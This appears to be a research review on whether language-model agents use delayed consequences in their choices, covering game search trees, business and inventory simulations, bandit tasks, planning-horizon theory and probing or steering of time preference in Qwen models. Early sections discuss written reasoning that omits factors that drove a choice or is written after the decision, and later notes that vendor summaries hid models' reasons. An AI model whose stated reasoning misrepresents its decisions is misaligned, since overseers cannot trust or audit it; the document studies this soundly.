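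### How written reasoning differs from a probe

Written reasoning can be read without a probe or access to activations. But a model doesn't always write its reasoning down, and what it writes may not reflect the computation that produces its choice. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts written reasoning as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guide the decision. Reasoning can fail this standard by leaving out a consequence that influenced the choice, or by describing one that didn't.

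Language models often omit relevant information from what they write. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites evidence that when reasoning models rely on a hint, they mention it less than 20% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues used probes to decode facts, such as an opponent's strategy, from models playing games with hidden information, and also asked the models about those facts directly. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons, so an agent that never mentions a loss may still have represented it.

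The opposite error, assuming that a model used a consequence because it wrote it down, matters more here. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A loss worked out after the choice can't have affected that choice. A written consequence is therefore good evidence that the model could work it out, but not that the model used it to decide.

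### Search trees from a board game

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* examines this question in four-in-a-row, the game that van Opheusden and colleagues used to measure human planning depth. The researchers ran a tournament among 27 language models and analyzed 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose complete reasoning they could read. GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree, which records the first moves the model considered, the replies it expected to each, and so on. A person also converted 140 traces by hand. The two trees matched exactly for 75% of them, and the typical mismatch was a single move.

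The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth that ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 plies across models, compared with the 4 to 6 plies estimated for people. Models that considered more first moves won more games, but among models that considered equally many first moves, searching deeper made no significant difference to how many games they won.

The researchers then tested which rule for using the tree best predicted the model's move. Every rule starts from a score h(s) for a position s, based on features such as two or three pieces in an open line. The full-tree rule applies this score at the end of each line the model wrote out. It then passes the scores back to the first move, assuming that each player makes its best move. The myopic rule scores the position right after the first move and ignores everything later. The discount rule mixes the two:

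V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ V(s′),

where s′ is the next position with the highest value if the model is to move, or the lowest if the opponent is. If the text goes no further, V(s) is just h(s). Setting γ to 1 gives the full-tree rule, and setting it to 0 gives the myopic rule.

Suppose a model considers two moves. The first leads to a position worth 5, but the model writes that the opponent's reply would reduce this to −4. The second leads to a position worth 3, which the reply would reduce to 2. The full-tree rule predicts that the model will choose the second move, and the myopic rule predicts the first. The discount rule values the moves at 5 − 9γ and 3 − γ, so it predicts the first move when γ is below 0.25.

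Thirteen of the 14 models produced enough usable trees to be fitted. The myopic rule predicted the moves of all 13 better than the full-tree rule did. The myopic rule alone was right on 1,236 turns, and the full-tree rule alone on 512. The fitted γ was close to zero for all 13 models.

In a recovery test like those described earlier, the researchers simulated choices from both rules, and the fit identified the right one for 12 of the 13 models. They also replaced their features with a more generic set. The myopic rule still fitted better for every model, but γ was zero for only ten of them and 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the others. So for a few models, the finding that later moves have almost no weight depends on which features the fit uses to score a position.

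The full-tree rule could also fail for a model that does use its lookahead. The 140 hand-converted traces contained 800 first moves but only 186 replies, so the rule often compares a move the model explored with moves it left unexplored. A position usually looks worse after the opponent's reply. If models explore the moves they go on to choose more than the others, the rule will lower those moves' scores. The recovery test can't detect this problem, because its simulated players follow one of the two rules exactly.

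### Removing parts of the reasoning

The researchers also deleted some of the written lookahead in three models' traces to test its role. Claude Opus 4.7 first labeled each paragraph of a trace by its function, the first move it belonged to, and how many moves ahead it looked. The researchers then removed selected paragraphs, gave each model its shortened reasoning, and made it answer almost immediately.

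When the researchers removed only the paragraphs that announced the final decision, the move changed in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows how often the move changed when they also removed a branch, meaning the analysis of one first move.

| What the researchers did after removing the final decision | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the chosen move's branch | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
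| Put back its paragraphs about the first move alone | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Also put back those about the opponent's reply alone | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Removed the largest branch of another move instead | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Deleting the written analysis of the chosen move clearly affects the choice, but restoring only the paragraphs about the first move removes about nine-tenths of that effect, with the deeper analysis still missing. This supports the myopic fit without relying on a scoring formula.

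Deleting text may exaggerate the influence of reasoning. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared editing Qwen3-4B's written reasoning with patching its activations. In the editing test, 88.2% of the written steps affected the answer, versus 76.9% with patching. If the same bias applies here, the 32–60% figures may be too high, but the finding that the deeper text has a small effect becomes more convincing.

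A more serious problem is that a paragraph about the first move alone may contain a verdict, such as "this move looks strong", that the model reached by looking three moves ahead. Once that verdict is restored, the model can repeat its choice without the deeper analysis. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the analysis had no influence while the model was writing. To test that, researchers could delete the deeper analysis as soon as it appears and let the model continue its reasoning from there.

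### Delayed losses in a simulated business

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a simulation in which early rewards compete with later losses, unlike in four-in-a-row. A language model buys produce for a wholesaler over 90 days. If it fails to deliver everything a restaurant ordered, the restaurant may order less in the following weeks. Three weeks of 10% shortfalls reduce a customer's order volume by two-thirds. The model can protect these later sales by setting up cover, a standing instruction to buy missing goods locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

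The 18 tasks cover six businesses, each in three versions. In the first version customers don't react to shortfalls, in the second they do, and in the third they do and the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. The records on the first morning are identical in all three, so a model can't tell at the start which version it has. Across 859 runs of 16 models, only three models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule.

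The researchers looked at nine models in detail. In 69 of the 323 runs where customers reacted to shortfalls, the model wrote that falling orders were linked to its own shortfalls. It extended cover to all six customers within three days in only 12 of those 69 runs. Grok 4.7 wrote down the link in 26 runs but acted in time in none of them, while unprotected customers cut their orders by 80% or more.

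The models did not necessarily miss the effect in the other 254 runs. Gemini 4 Argon had usually covered every customer by day 14, so it had few falling orders to explain. Other runs look more like limited foresight. On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand, and it did not set up cover until day 71.

Models also failed to follow their own forecasts. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down how much of a product it expected to sell, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. After shortages, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote notes calling for more stock in 50 cases but raised their orders in only 8 of them. When Bansal and colleagues replayed these episodes with the noted orders placed, the business ended the quarter better off by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, so the models were wrong to order less than their notes called for.

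The version without customer reactions helps test whether a rise in cover reflects learning from a delayed loss. Between day 14 and the end of the quarter, none of the nine models showed a reliably larger rise when customers reacted than when they didn't. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, increased its cover by 13 percentage points when customers reacted and by 26 points when they didn't. This measure misses anything a model learned in the first two weeks.

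Some of the neglect may be forgetting. Each morning starts a new conversation, and the model knows about earlier days only from the business records and its own notebook, so a diagnosis that isn't in either can't affect the next morning's orders. In 15 of its 54 runs, Gemini 4 Argon went at least 40 days without saving a note, largely because it kept trying to write notes above the size limit.

Another problem is that most companies provide only a model-written summary of their models' reasoning. Astra's and Sol's notebooks contained a reason for holding back orders in 91 cases, and the summaries of their reasoning explained none of these. DeepSeek's unsummarized reasoning explained 43 of 45 cases.

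### What training changed

Bansal and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by reinforcement learning. They restored the business to a morning between days 60 and 85 of an earlier run by another model and let Qwen finish the quarter four times. An attempt earned a reward if its final profit beat that of the original run. The table compares the model before and after training, tested over 12 quarters with the same instructions on a business it had not seen.

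| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized in its reasoning that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Next-day order after a shortage, relative to the product's average | 1.11 times | 1.18 times |
| Times it switched cover off, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Average result per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

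The model's behavior improved with almost no change in what it recognized, so missing knowledge probably wasn't the main obstacle. The profit gain is uncertain, at $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133.

However, the recognition score and the largest behavioral change concern different consequences. The score measures whether the model recognizes that empty shelves hide demand, while cover protects against customers ordering less after a shortfall. It is fairer to compare the score with orders after a shortage, which improved modestly. The instructions also included covering every customer from the first day, so the model may have switched cover off less often because it followed this advice more steadily, not because it gave later losses more weight.

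The untrained model's worst quarter supports this reading. After a partial shortfall, one customer placed a normal order for onions, and the model wrongly concluded that cover wasn't worth its price. It switched cover off 31 times in two days, and the resulting shortfalls cost it more than $4,000 in lost future demand. This was a failure of prediction, because the model's forecast of what would happen had changed.

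Acting on one delayed consequence doesn't ensure a good plan for the others. Better follow-through led the trained model to spend $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. About 90% of this spending happened while the model had unused wholesale offers it could afford. Its instructions discouraged large stocks, so it relied on emergency purchases to fill the gaps.

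### When a model responds too strongly

A similar simulation shows errors in the other direction. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), four models managed an importer's stock for 26 weeks and explained every order in writing. Hidden problems, such as a blocked port, came and went. The models named 84–88% of these problems, usually within a week. In the scenarios where problems lasted longest, they still ran out of stock in 34–43% of the weeks in which they had correctly named a problem.

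Those percentages partly reflect how severe the problems were. Across all scenarios, each model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it named the problem (24–34%) than in weeks when it missed one (11–19%), because serious problems are easier to notice. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. The percentages therefore don't measure the share of weeks in which a model knew what to do and didn't do it.

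To compare costs fairly, Deb and Krishnan built a reference player that saw the same weekly information as the models but also knew the exact probabilities behind the simulation. They scored each model on a scale where 0 meant its costs equaled those of a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs, and 1 meant they equaled the reference player's. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49, while Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored below 0.

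The two lowest-scoring models ran out of stock least often after a correct diagnosis, but their records suggest that they spent too much on protection. When a canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro diagnosed the closure. It then locked in its freight rates for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 units, although 117 were already on the way and demand was about 20 a week. An agent that cared too little about the future would tend to avoid such costs. In this case the model seems to have had trouble turning its diagnosis into an order of the right size.

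### Correct calculations followed by greedy choices

An earlier study found a gap between reasoning and action in a much simpler task. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons with unknown average rewards. Trying a new button may pay less now but gives information that is useful later. They told Google's Gemma 2 27B to follow a standard method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), which gives each button the value

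UCB = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number for that button. The second term is larger for buttons the agent has tried less, and infinite for a button it has never tried. The method always picks the button with the highest value.

The model identified the right button in its calculations 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. In one example, it calculated an infinite value for the untried buttons and 1.47 for a green button it had already tried. It wrote that the untried buttons had high priority, then pressed the green one.

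The model was told to act on the numbers it had just written, and it failed to carry out that last step. Its choice looks short-sighted because it gives up later information for a familiar reward, but discounting later rewards can't explain it, since infinity is larger than 1.47 at any discount factor. When Schmied and colleagues made the model try every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as the UCB method.

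They also used reinforcement learning to train smaller Gemma 2 models on the models' own reasoning. With ten buttons, training increased the share that the 2B model tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward for each new button during training raised that share from about 50% to 70%. These models are far smaller than those in the business simulations, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

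### Why a model might ignore its own lookahead

The four-in-a-row study offers three explanations for its results, which could all be true. The first is that the models may not reliably pass values back up the tree. After describing a strong reply by the opponent, a model has to find that reply in a long text, compare it with the other replies, and lower its estimate of the first move. The bandit results make this explanation plausible, because Gemma 2 27B often failed at the simpler step of picking the largest number from a short list it had just written.

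Another possibility is that models choose moves by a rule such as responding to obvious threats, without comparing the outcomes of whole sequences of moves. This fits the finding that models won more games if they gave more weight to the opponent's threats. Calling such a rule "myopic" overstates how much it ignores the future. An opponent's three pieces in an open line matter only because a fourth may follow, so a player that scores the position right after its own move already takes some account of the opponent's next move.

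The last explanation is that models give distant predictions less weight, justifiably, because those predictions are less reliable. If a model represents each further move correctly 80% of the time, its representation of the board four moves ahead is right only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Weighting each position by its reliability would then have the same effect as a discount factor of 0.8 per move. Similarly, Gabaix and Laibson describe a patient forecaster who seems impatient because distant estimates are noisy. But unreliability alone would justify a weight near zero only if the predictions were very poor after a single reply.

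The researchers also suggest why models write out lookahead that they don't use. Deep search takes effort for people, and they tend to stop when it no longer helps. A language model may be under little pressure to save effort, so unused analysis can remain in its reasoning.

None of these explanations involves impatience. Both terms of the study's discount rule estimate who is winning, one from the position after the first move and the other from later positions. The γ in this study is therefore not the agent's discount factor, which would weigh a reward now against a reward later. A player that cared only about winning, however long it took, would still have a fitted γ of zero if it relied on the first estimate and ignored the second.

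Impatience is a more plausible explanation in the business simulation, where protection costs money now and the loss comes later. However, Sobotka and colleagues found that models also failed to act on their stated beliefs in games with immediate payoffs. Adding the probe-decoded beliefs to the prompt changed the models' moves but did not consistently improve their payoffs. A researcher would therefore need to run the immediate-consequence control described earlier before concluding that the delay caused the failure.

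## Telling a short-horizon preference from other causes of neglect

In a joint test, an agent may represent a delayed loss and still choose the option that leads to it. The agent may have given the loss little weight because it comes late, but several other causes would produce the same result. One is a leaning toward safe play, as in the chess network. Another cause may explain why the language models wrote out an opponent's reply and then ignored it. A researcher can narrow down the cause by changing one feature of the decision at a time and checking whether the agent's choice changes.

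### Five causes and the tests that separate them

In the locked-door example, option A gives a reward of 3 now and a loss of 10 after four steps, while option B gives 0. A probe detects the coming loss, but the agent still takes A. The table lists five possible causes and the choice we would expect under each if the researcher makes the loss immediate, makes it larger, guarantees that the lock always works, states the loss in the prompt, or patches the representation of the loss into the part of the network that selects the action.

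| Cause of the neglect | Immediate loss | Larger loss | Guaranteed lock | Loss stated in the prompt | Loss patched into the decision site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent discounts late outcomes | B | B, once the loss is large enough | A | A | A |
| A habit or value unrelated to time favors A | A | A, or B above the same size at every delay | A | A | A |
| The agent distrusts distant predictions | B | B, once the loss is large enough | B | B, if it believes the statement | A, unless the patch also carries confidence |
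| The information never reaches the decision | B, if near losses have a working route | A | A | B | B |
| The agent doesn't mark the lock as bad | A | A | A | B, if the statement gives the cost | B, if the patch carries the cost |

Distrust of distant predictions can look like discounting. A patient agent that expects its four-step forecasts to come true 24% of the time makes the same choices here as an agent with γ = 0.7. If the four-step outcome is guaranteed, the patient agent should value it at the full 10 and take B, while the discounter should still take A.

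The guarantee has to cover whatever the agent doubts. If the agent doubts its own calculation rather than the lock, the researcher may need to state that someone has confirmed the outcome. As with any stated consequence, the researcher should also include items where the loss is too small to matter, to check that the agent isn't just reacting to the emphasis.

An agent that always takes the first option listed will take A even when the loss is immediate, and swapping the options will reveal the habit. Unlike this habit, a competing value, such as a liking for new rooms, can be outweighed by a large enough loss, and the loss needed should be the same at every delay. For a discounter with γ = 0.7, by contrast, the loss needed rises from 4.3 after one step to 12.5 after four.

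A model may neglect a later loss because it gives no weight to anything after two steps, or because information about the loss never reaches its decision. Raising the loss doesn't help to tell these causes apart, but stating the loss in the prompt can, because it gives the information another way to reach the decision without making the loss come sooner.

Patching is the hardest of these tests to run. The researcher first has to find the decision site, a layer and position where swapping activations changes the choice when the loss is near. The inserted activations should come from items where the loss is four steps away. Activations from an item with an immediate loss would also encode that the loss is near, so a discounter would switch too. One option is to take the average activations for neglected items with the loss, subtract the average for those without it, and add the difference at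 the decision site. If the agent still takes A, this is only weak evidence against a routing problem, since the decision site may encode the loss in another form.

### Why a shorter planning horizon can be better

Agents often have good reason to distrust distant predictions. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that an agent with an inaccurate model of its world can get more reward by planning with a shorter horizon, even when computation is not a constraint. The paper distinguishes the discount factor that defines the agent's true goal (0.99 in the experiments) from the one the agent plans with.

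The agent estimates from limited data how its world works, then follows the plan that is best under that estimate. If it plans with γ = 0, its choice depends only on immediate rewards, so (barring ties) the same plan is best whatever it estimates about later states. As γ rises, more plans could be best under some estimate. In a world with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible plans could be best when γ is high enough. With more candidates, the agent is more likely to choose a plan that looks good only because its estimate is wrong. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting in statistics, where a complicated model fits the noise in its data.

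They also prove an upper limit on the reward the agent loses, which holds with high probability. If H stands for 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter to the planner, the limit is

loss ≤ R × [(H₀ − H) + 2εH²].

Here R is the largest possible reward per step, H₀ is the horizon of the true goal (100 steps at a discount factor of 0.99), and ε measures the uncertainty left by the data. As the agent's planning horizon H grows, the loss from ignoring later rewards (H₀ − H) shrinks, while the loss from acting on a wrong estimate (2εH²) grows quadratically.

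If we treat ε as fixed, the limit is lowest at H = 1/(4ε). For ε = 0.01 this is 25 steps, well short of 100. Quadrupling the data would halve ε and double the best horizon to 50 steps. In the full result, ε also grows slowly with the number of plans that could be best. The limit is far above the losses in the experiments, so its shape is more informative than its exact values.

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction in 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions, using between 5 and 50 short runs as data. The best γ for planning averaged no more than about 0.65, although the true goal used 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data in nearly every world. In a larger problem, a moderate search depth earned the most reward for a fixed number of simulated runs, and the best depth also increased as the researchers raised that number from 5,000 to 100,000.

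Newer systems that plan with a world model, a network trained to predict how the environment will change, behave similarly. *HaM-World* (2026) reports that the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks tested. At 20 steps, returns on three of them were 9–86% lower than at the system's usual horizon of 6. In *ProWorld* (2026), the success rate was 66% with a horizon of 3, 78% with 5 and 60% with 20.

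Each prediction builds on the last, so small errors accumulate. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds that planners can exploit a model's errors. A planner looks for the plan with the highest predicted value, which may be a plan whose value the model badly overestimates. Shorter planning does not always solve this, since a low discount factor has helped in some settings and done harm in others (*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

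Gabaix and Laibson's patient forecaster would wait for a late reward once it had a reliable forecast. But an agent whose forecasts were poor throughout training may have learned a short horizon as a fixed rule. It might still take A when the late reward is guaranteed, just as a discounter would. By the definition used here, it would have a preference limit, even though better forecasts during training might have prevented it. A researcher could test whether poor forecasts caused the limit by retraining copies of the agent with more accurate information and measuring whether their horizons lengthen.

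### A planner that could not use what its model represented

A planner can fail to reach distant goals for reasons other than bad predictions. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of LeWorldModel, a world model, on a task in which an agent moves between two rooms. The version with the least accurate one-step predictions reached 80% of distant goals, while the other two reached 14% and 26%.

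*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) examined the version of the model with the most accurate predictions. This version reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Its predictions were still good 75 steps ahead, although the planner used only 25. The planner scored each plan by the distance between the model's activations for the predicted final state and those for the goal. This measure hardly rose beyond about 80 units of real distance and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could improve a plan's score.

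A linear probe nevertheless recovered the agent's position from the activations, explaining 99% of its variation (R² = 0.99). Singh then changed the planner's scoring rule without changing the model. Scoring plans by the distance between decoded positions raised success on the distant goals from 26% to 88%. Scoring them by a learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal, which also accounted for the wall between the rooms, raised it to 98%, the same rate as for near goals.

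Changing the scoring rule serves much the same purpose as the patching test in the table, because it lets the decision use information the network already had. Someone might have concluded from the original success rates alone that the agent cared less about distant goals. The evidence comes from one simple environment, with one training run per version. In the original developers' version of the model, using decoded positions raised success from 14% to 70%, but using the learned estimate raised it only to 34%.

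### Time preference inside Qwen3-4B

Most of the money questions in the two studies of Qwen3 models state every reward and delay, so limited foresight probably doesn't explain a short-sighted answer.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used four methods, including probes and activation patching, to find where Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 processes time preference. All four pointed to layers 17–35 of its 36 layers, though some parts of that range mattered much more than others. In 71 pairs of prompts, patching the attention output of layer 24 removed an average of 56% of the difference within each pair in how strongly the model favored one option. Patching any other attention or feed-forward output removed less than half.

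Their best probe, at layer 26, classified answers as short-term or long-term with 99.2% accuracy. Its input was the activations for a question followed by one possible answer. For instance, an answer about troubleshooting counted as short-term and one about building a culture as long-term. A probe at layer 0 was already about 80% accurate, so much of the signal probably came from the wording. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 50%, which argues against memorization but doesn't rule out wording as the source. The probe did not measure the model's preference, since an agent could recognize long-term answers perfectly and still put no value on late outcomes.

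The researchers also estimated discount rates with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and more money later. They tested the original Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B rather than the version they had probed. In the hyperbolic formula, a sum paid after D days is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its face value. The estimates of k were 0.0025 for the 4B model and 0.0016 for the 8B model, compared with 0.013 for people. A payment of $100 in 100 days would be worth $80 now at the 4B model's rate and about $43 at the human rate.

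A second method gave a different result. For each question, Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sum until the model's choice flipped. The median k for the 4B model was 0.018, slightly above the human figure. In one case where the model wrote out its reasoning first, it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. That choice implies a k of at least 2.7, about a thousand times the questionnaire estimate. A single discount rate doesn't describe the model's choices across these conditions.

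In the deadline test, a habit of picking the first option could pass for patience. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose a ten-year investment about half the time even when only the six-month option could pay out before the deadline. Swapping the order of the options changed its answer in 94% of pairs for deadlines of one and five years, and in every pair for a deadline of two years. In that range, the model mostly chose whichever option came first. Order made no difference when the deadline matched one of the payout dates, six months or ten years. With no deadline, the model chose the ten-year option at least 92% of the time in either order, so it seems to favor the larger, later sum in that setting. Some larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, almost always chose the six-month option when the deadline was between one and five years.

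The researchers then steered the model by adding the direction from the layer-26 probe at different layers, and measured the average log probability of long-term answers minus that of short-term ones. Without steering, the difference was 0.17. Steering at a moderate strength raised it to about 0.7 at layers 19–22, but the same strength raised it only to 0.40 at layer 26. The strongest setting, at layer 22, increased the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of 3.4.

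Layer 26 was therefore the best layer for reading the direction but not for changing the model's behavior. This may be because a change at an earlier layer can affect more of the later computation. For the patching test in the table, it would make sense to try a range of layers, not only the one where the probe works best.

### What steering changed in Qwen3-32B

Mráz and Shenk measured how much larger a later sum had to be for Qwen3-32B to choose it over an immediate one, using delays from one hour to ten years. Without steering, the later sum had to be 2.67 times the immediate one on average. Strong steering toward the short term raised this to 8.34, and strong steering toward the long term lowered it to 1.12. At a delay of ten years, the required sum was more than 56 times larger under short-term steering than under long-term steering.

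Steering with the time direction rather than against it changed the required sum by a factor of 4.6 to 14.5, depending on the layer. For random directions of the same size, the factor was between 0.4 and 1.7, sometimes lowering the sum and sometimes raising it, so the result is not simply an effect of disturbing the network.

Steering had most of its effect at long delays. A change in the model's discount rate would produce this pattern, but so would a change in the probability the model assigned to later payments being made. Repeating the experiment with guaranteed payments would help separate these explanations.

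The direction may represent more than time, since the long-term answers used to find it also tended to be more abstract, strategic and preventive. The probe based on this direction was 96% accurate on new answers with explicit time words but 77% accurate on those without. The direction also affects more than choices about money. Moderate steering toward the long term made the model's travel plans pass more commonsense checks, while the strongest steering made the plans worse.

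Steering the model on choices that involve no delay, such as a certain $50 today against an even chance of $120 today, could test whether the direction affects attitudes to risk as well as time. Mráz and Shenk also did not compare steering with telling the model to think long-term, so it isn't clear whether an instruction would have the same effect.

### Validating the method on agents with a known limit

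The best check of the combined method would be to test it on an agent whose limit is known because researchers built it in. No published study appears to test an internal probe together with choices on such agents. The closest studies use behavior alone.

*AquaMend* (2026) tested agents with lookahead fixed at two or three steps on tasks that required gathering a chain of evidence. The two-step and three-step agents did equally well when the chain had two steps. When it had three, the two-step agent's expected risk was 3.68, compared with 3.48 for both the three-step agent and exact planning. On the longest chain, neither agent did better than one with no lookahead. A behavioral horizon test should detect this pattern.

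Yao and colleagues tested whether they could recover known discount factors. For simulated agents with discount factors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95, one of their methods estimated 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98. The method ranked the agents correctly but made the less patient ones seem much more patient than they were. Hula and colleagues come closest to the opposite case, with simulated players that have a limited horizon and a discount factor fixed at 1.

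A proposed validation would combine these ideas by training two small networks on the locked-door task. One would use a discount factor of 0.6 but also learn to predict the state four steps after each choice, so that it computes distant states despite the low discount factor. The other would not discount, but its input would include only the part of the map within two steps, so it couldn't represent a lock whose cause lies outside that area.

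Both networks should refuse a gain of 3 now if a loss of 10 follows within two steps, and accept it if the loss comes three or more steps later. The discounter chooses this way because it counts the loss as 3.6 after two steps and 2.2 after three. A researcher who doesn't know which network is which would then run the joint test. On the neglected items, the probe should detect the loss in nearly every case for the discounter and, after the correction for false alarms, in almost none for the network with restricted lookahead.

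As a check, the researchers can raise the loss that arrives after four steps to 30. The discounted loss is then 3.9, so the discounter should now avoid it, while the other network should still accept it. If the discounter also accepts it, its choices may not depend on the part of the network that holds its predictions. The researchers would then have built a routing problem instead of a short-horizon preference. They could prevent this by making the network choose with a fixed formula that discounts the rewards it predicts.

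Similarly, the network with restricted lookahead should not have a learned estimate of what comes after its cutoff. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that no exponential discount factor reproduces a cutoff after a fixed number of steps, so some items should always distinguish an agent that discounts exponentially from one with a cutoff. But the paper's model of human planning adds a learned estimate of everything after the cutoff. With such an estimate, the restricted network could avoid a distant loss without looking that far ahead, and we would no longer know its horizon.

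Hiding part of the map guarantees the limit but makes the probe's task rather easy, because the information is missing from the input as well as the activations. A harder version would show both networks the whole map and train the restricted one to copy the choices of a two-step search. Its choices would be limited in the same way, but it might still represent later events, so the researchers could no longer be sure what the probe should find.

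Researchers could build the other causes in the table into further networks. One might have a fixed bonus for the first option listed, another might receive unreliable forecasts of distant states, and a third might have an output with no access to the network's predictions. A probe could detect the loss in all three, so researchers could use these networks to measure how often the joint test misclassifies another cause as a short-horizon preference, and whether the tests in the table correct the error.
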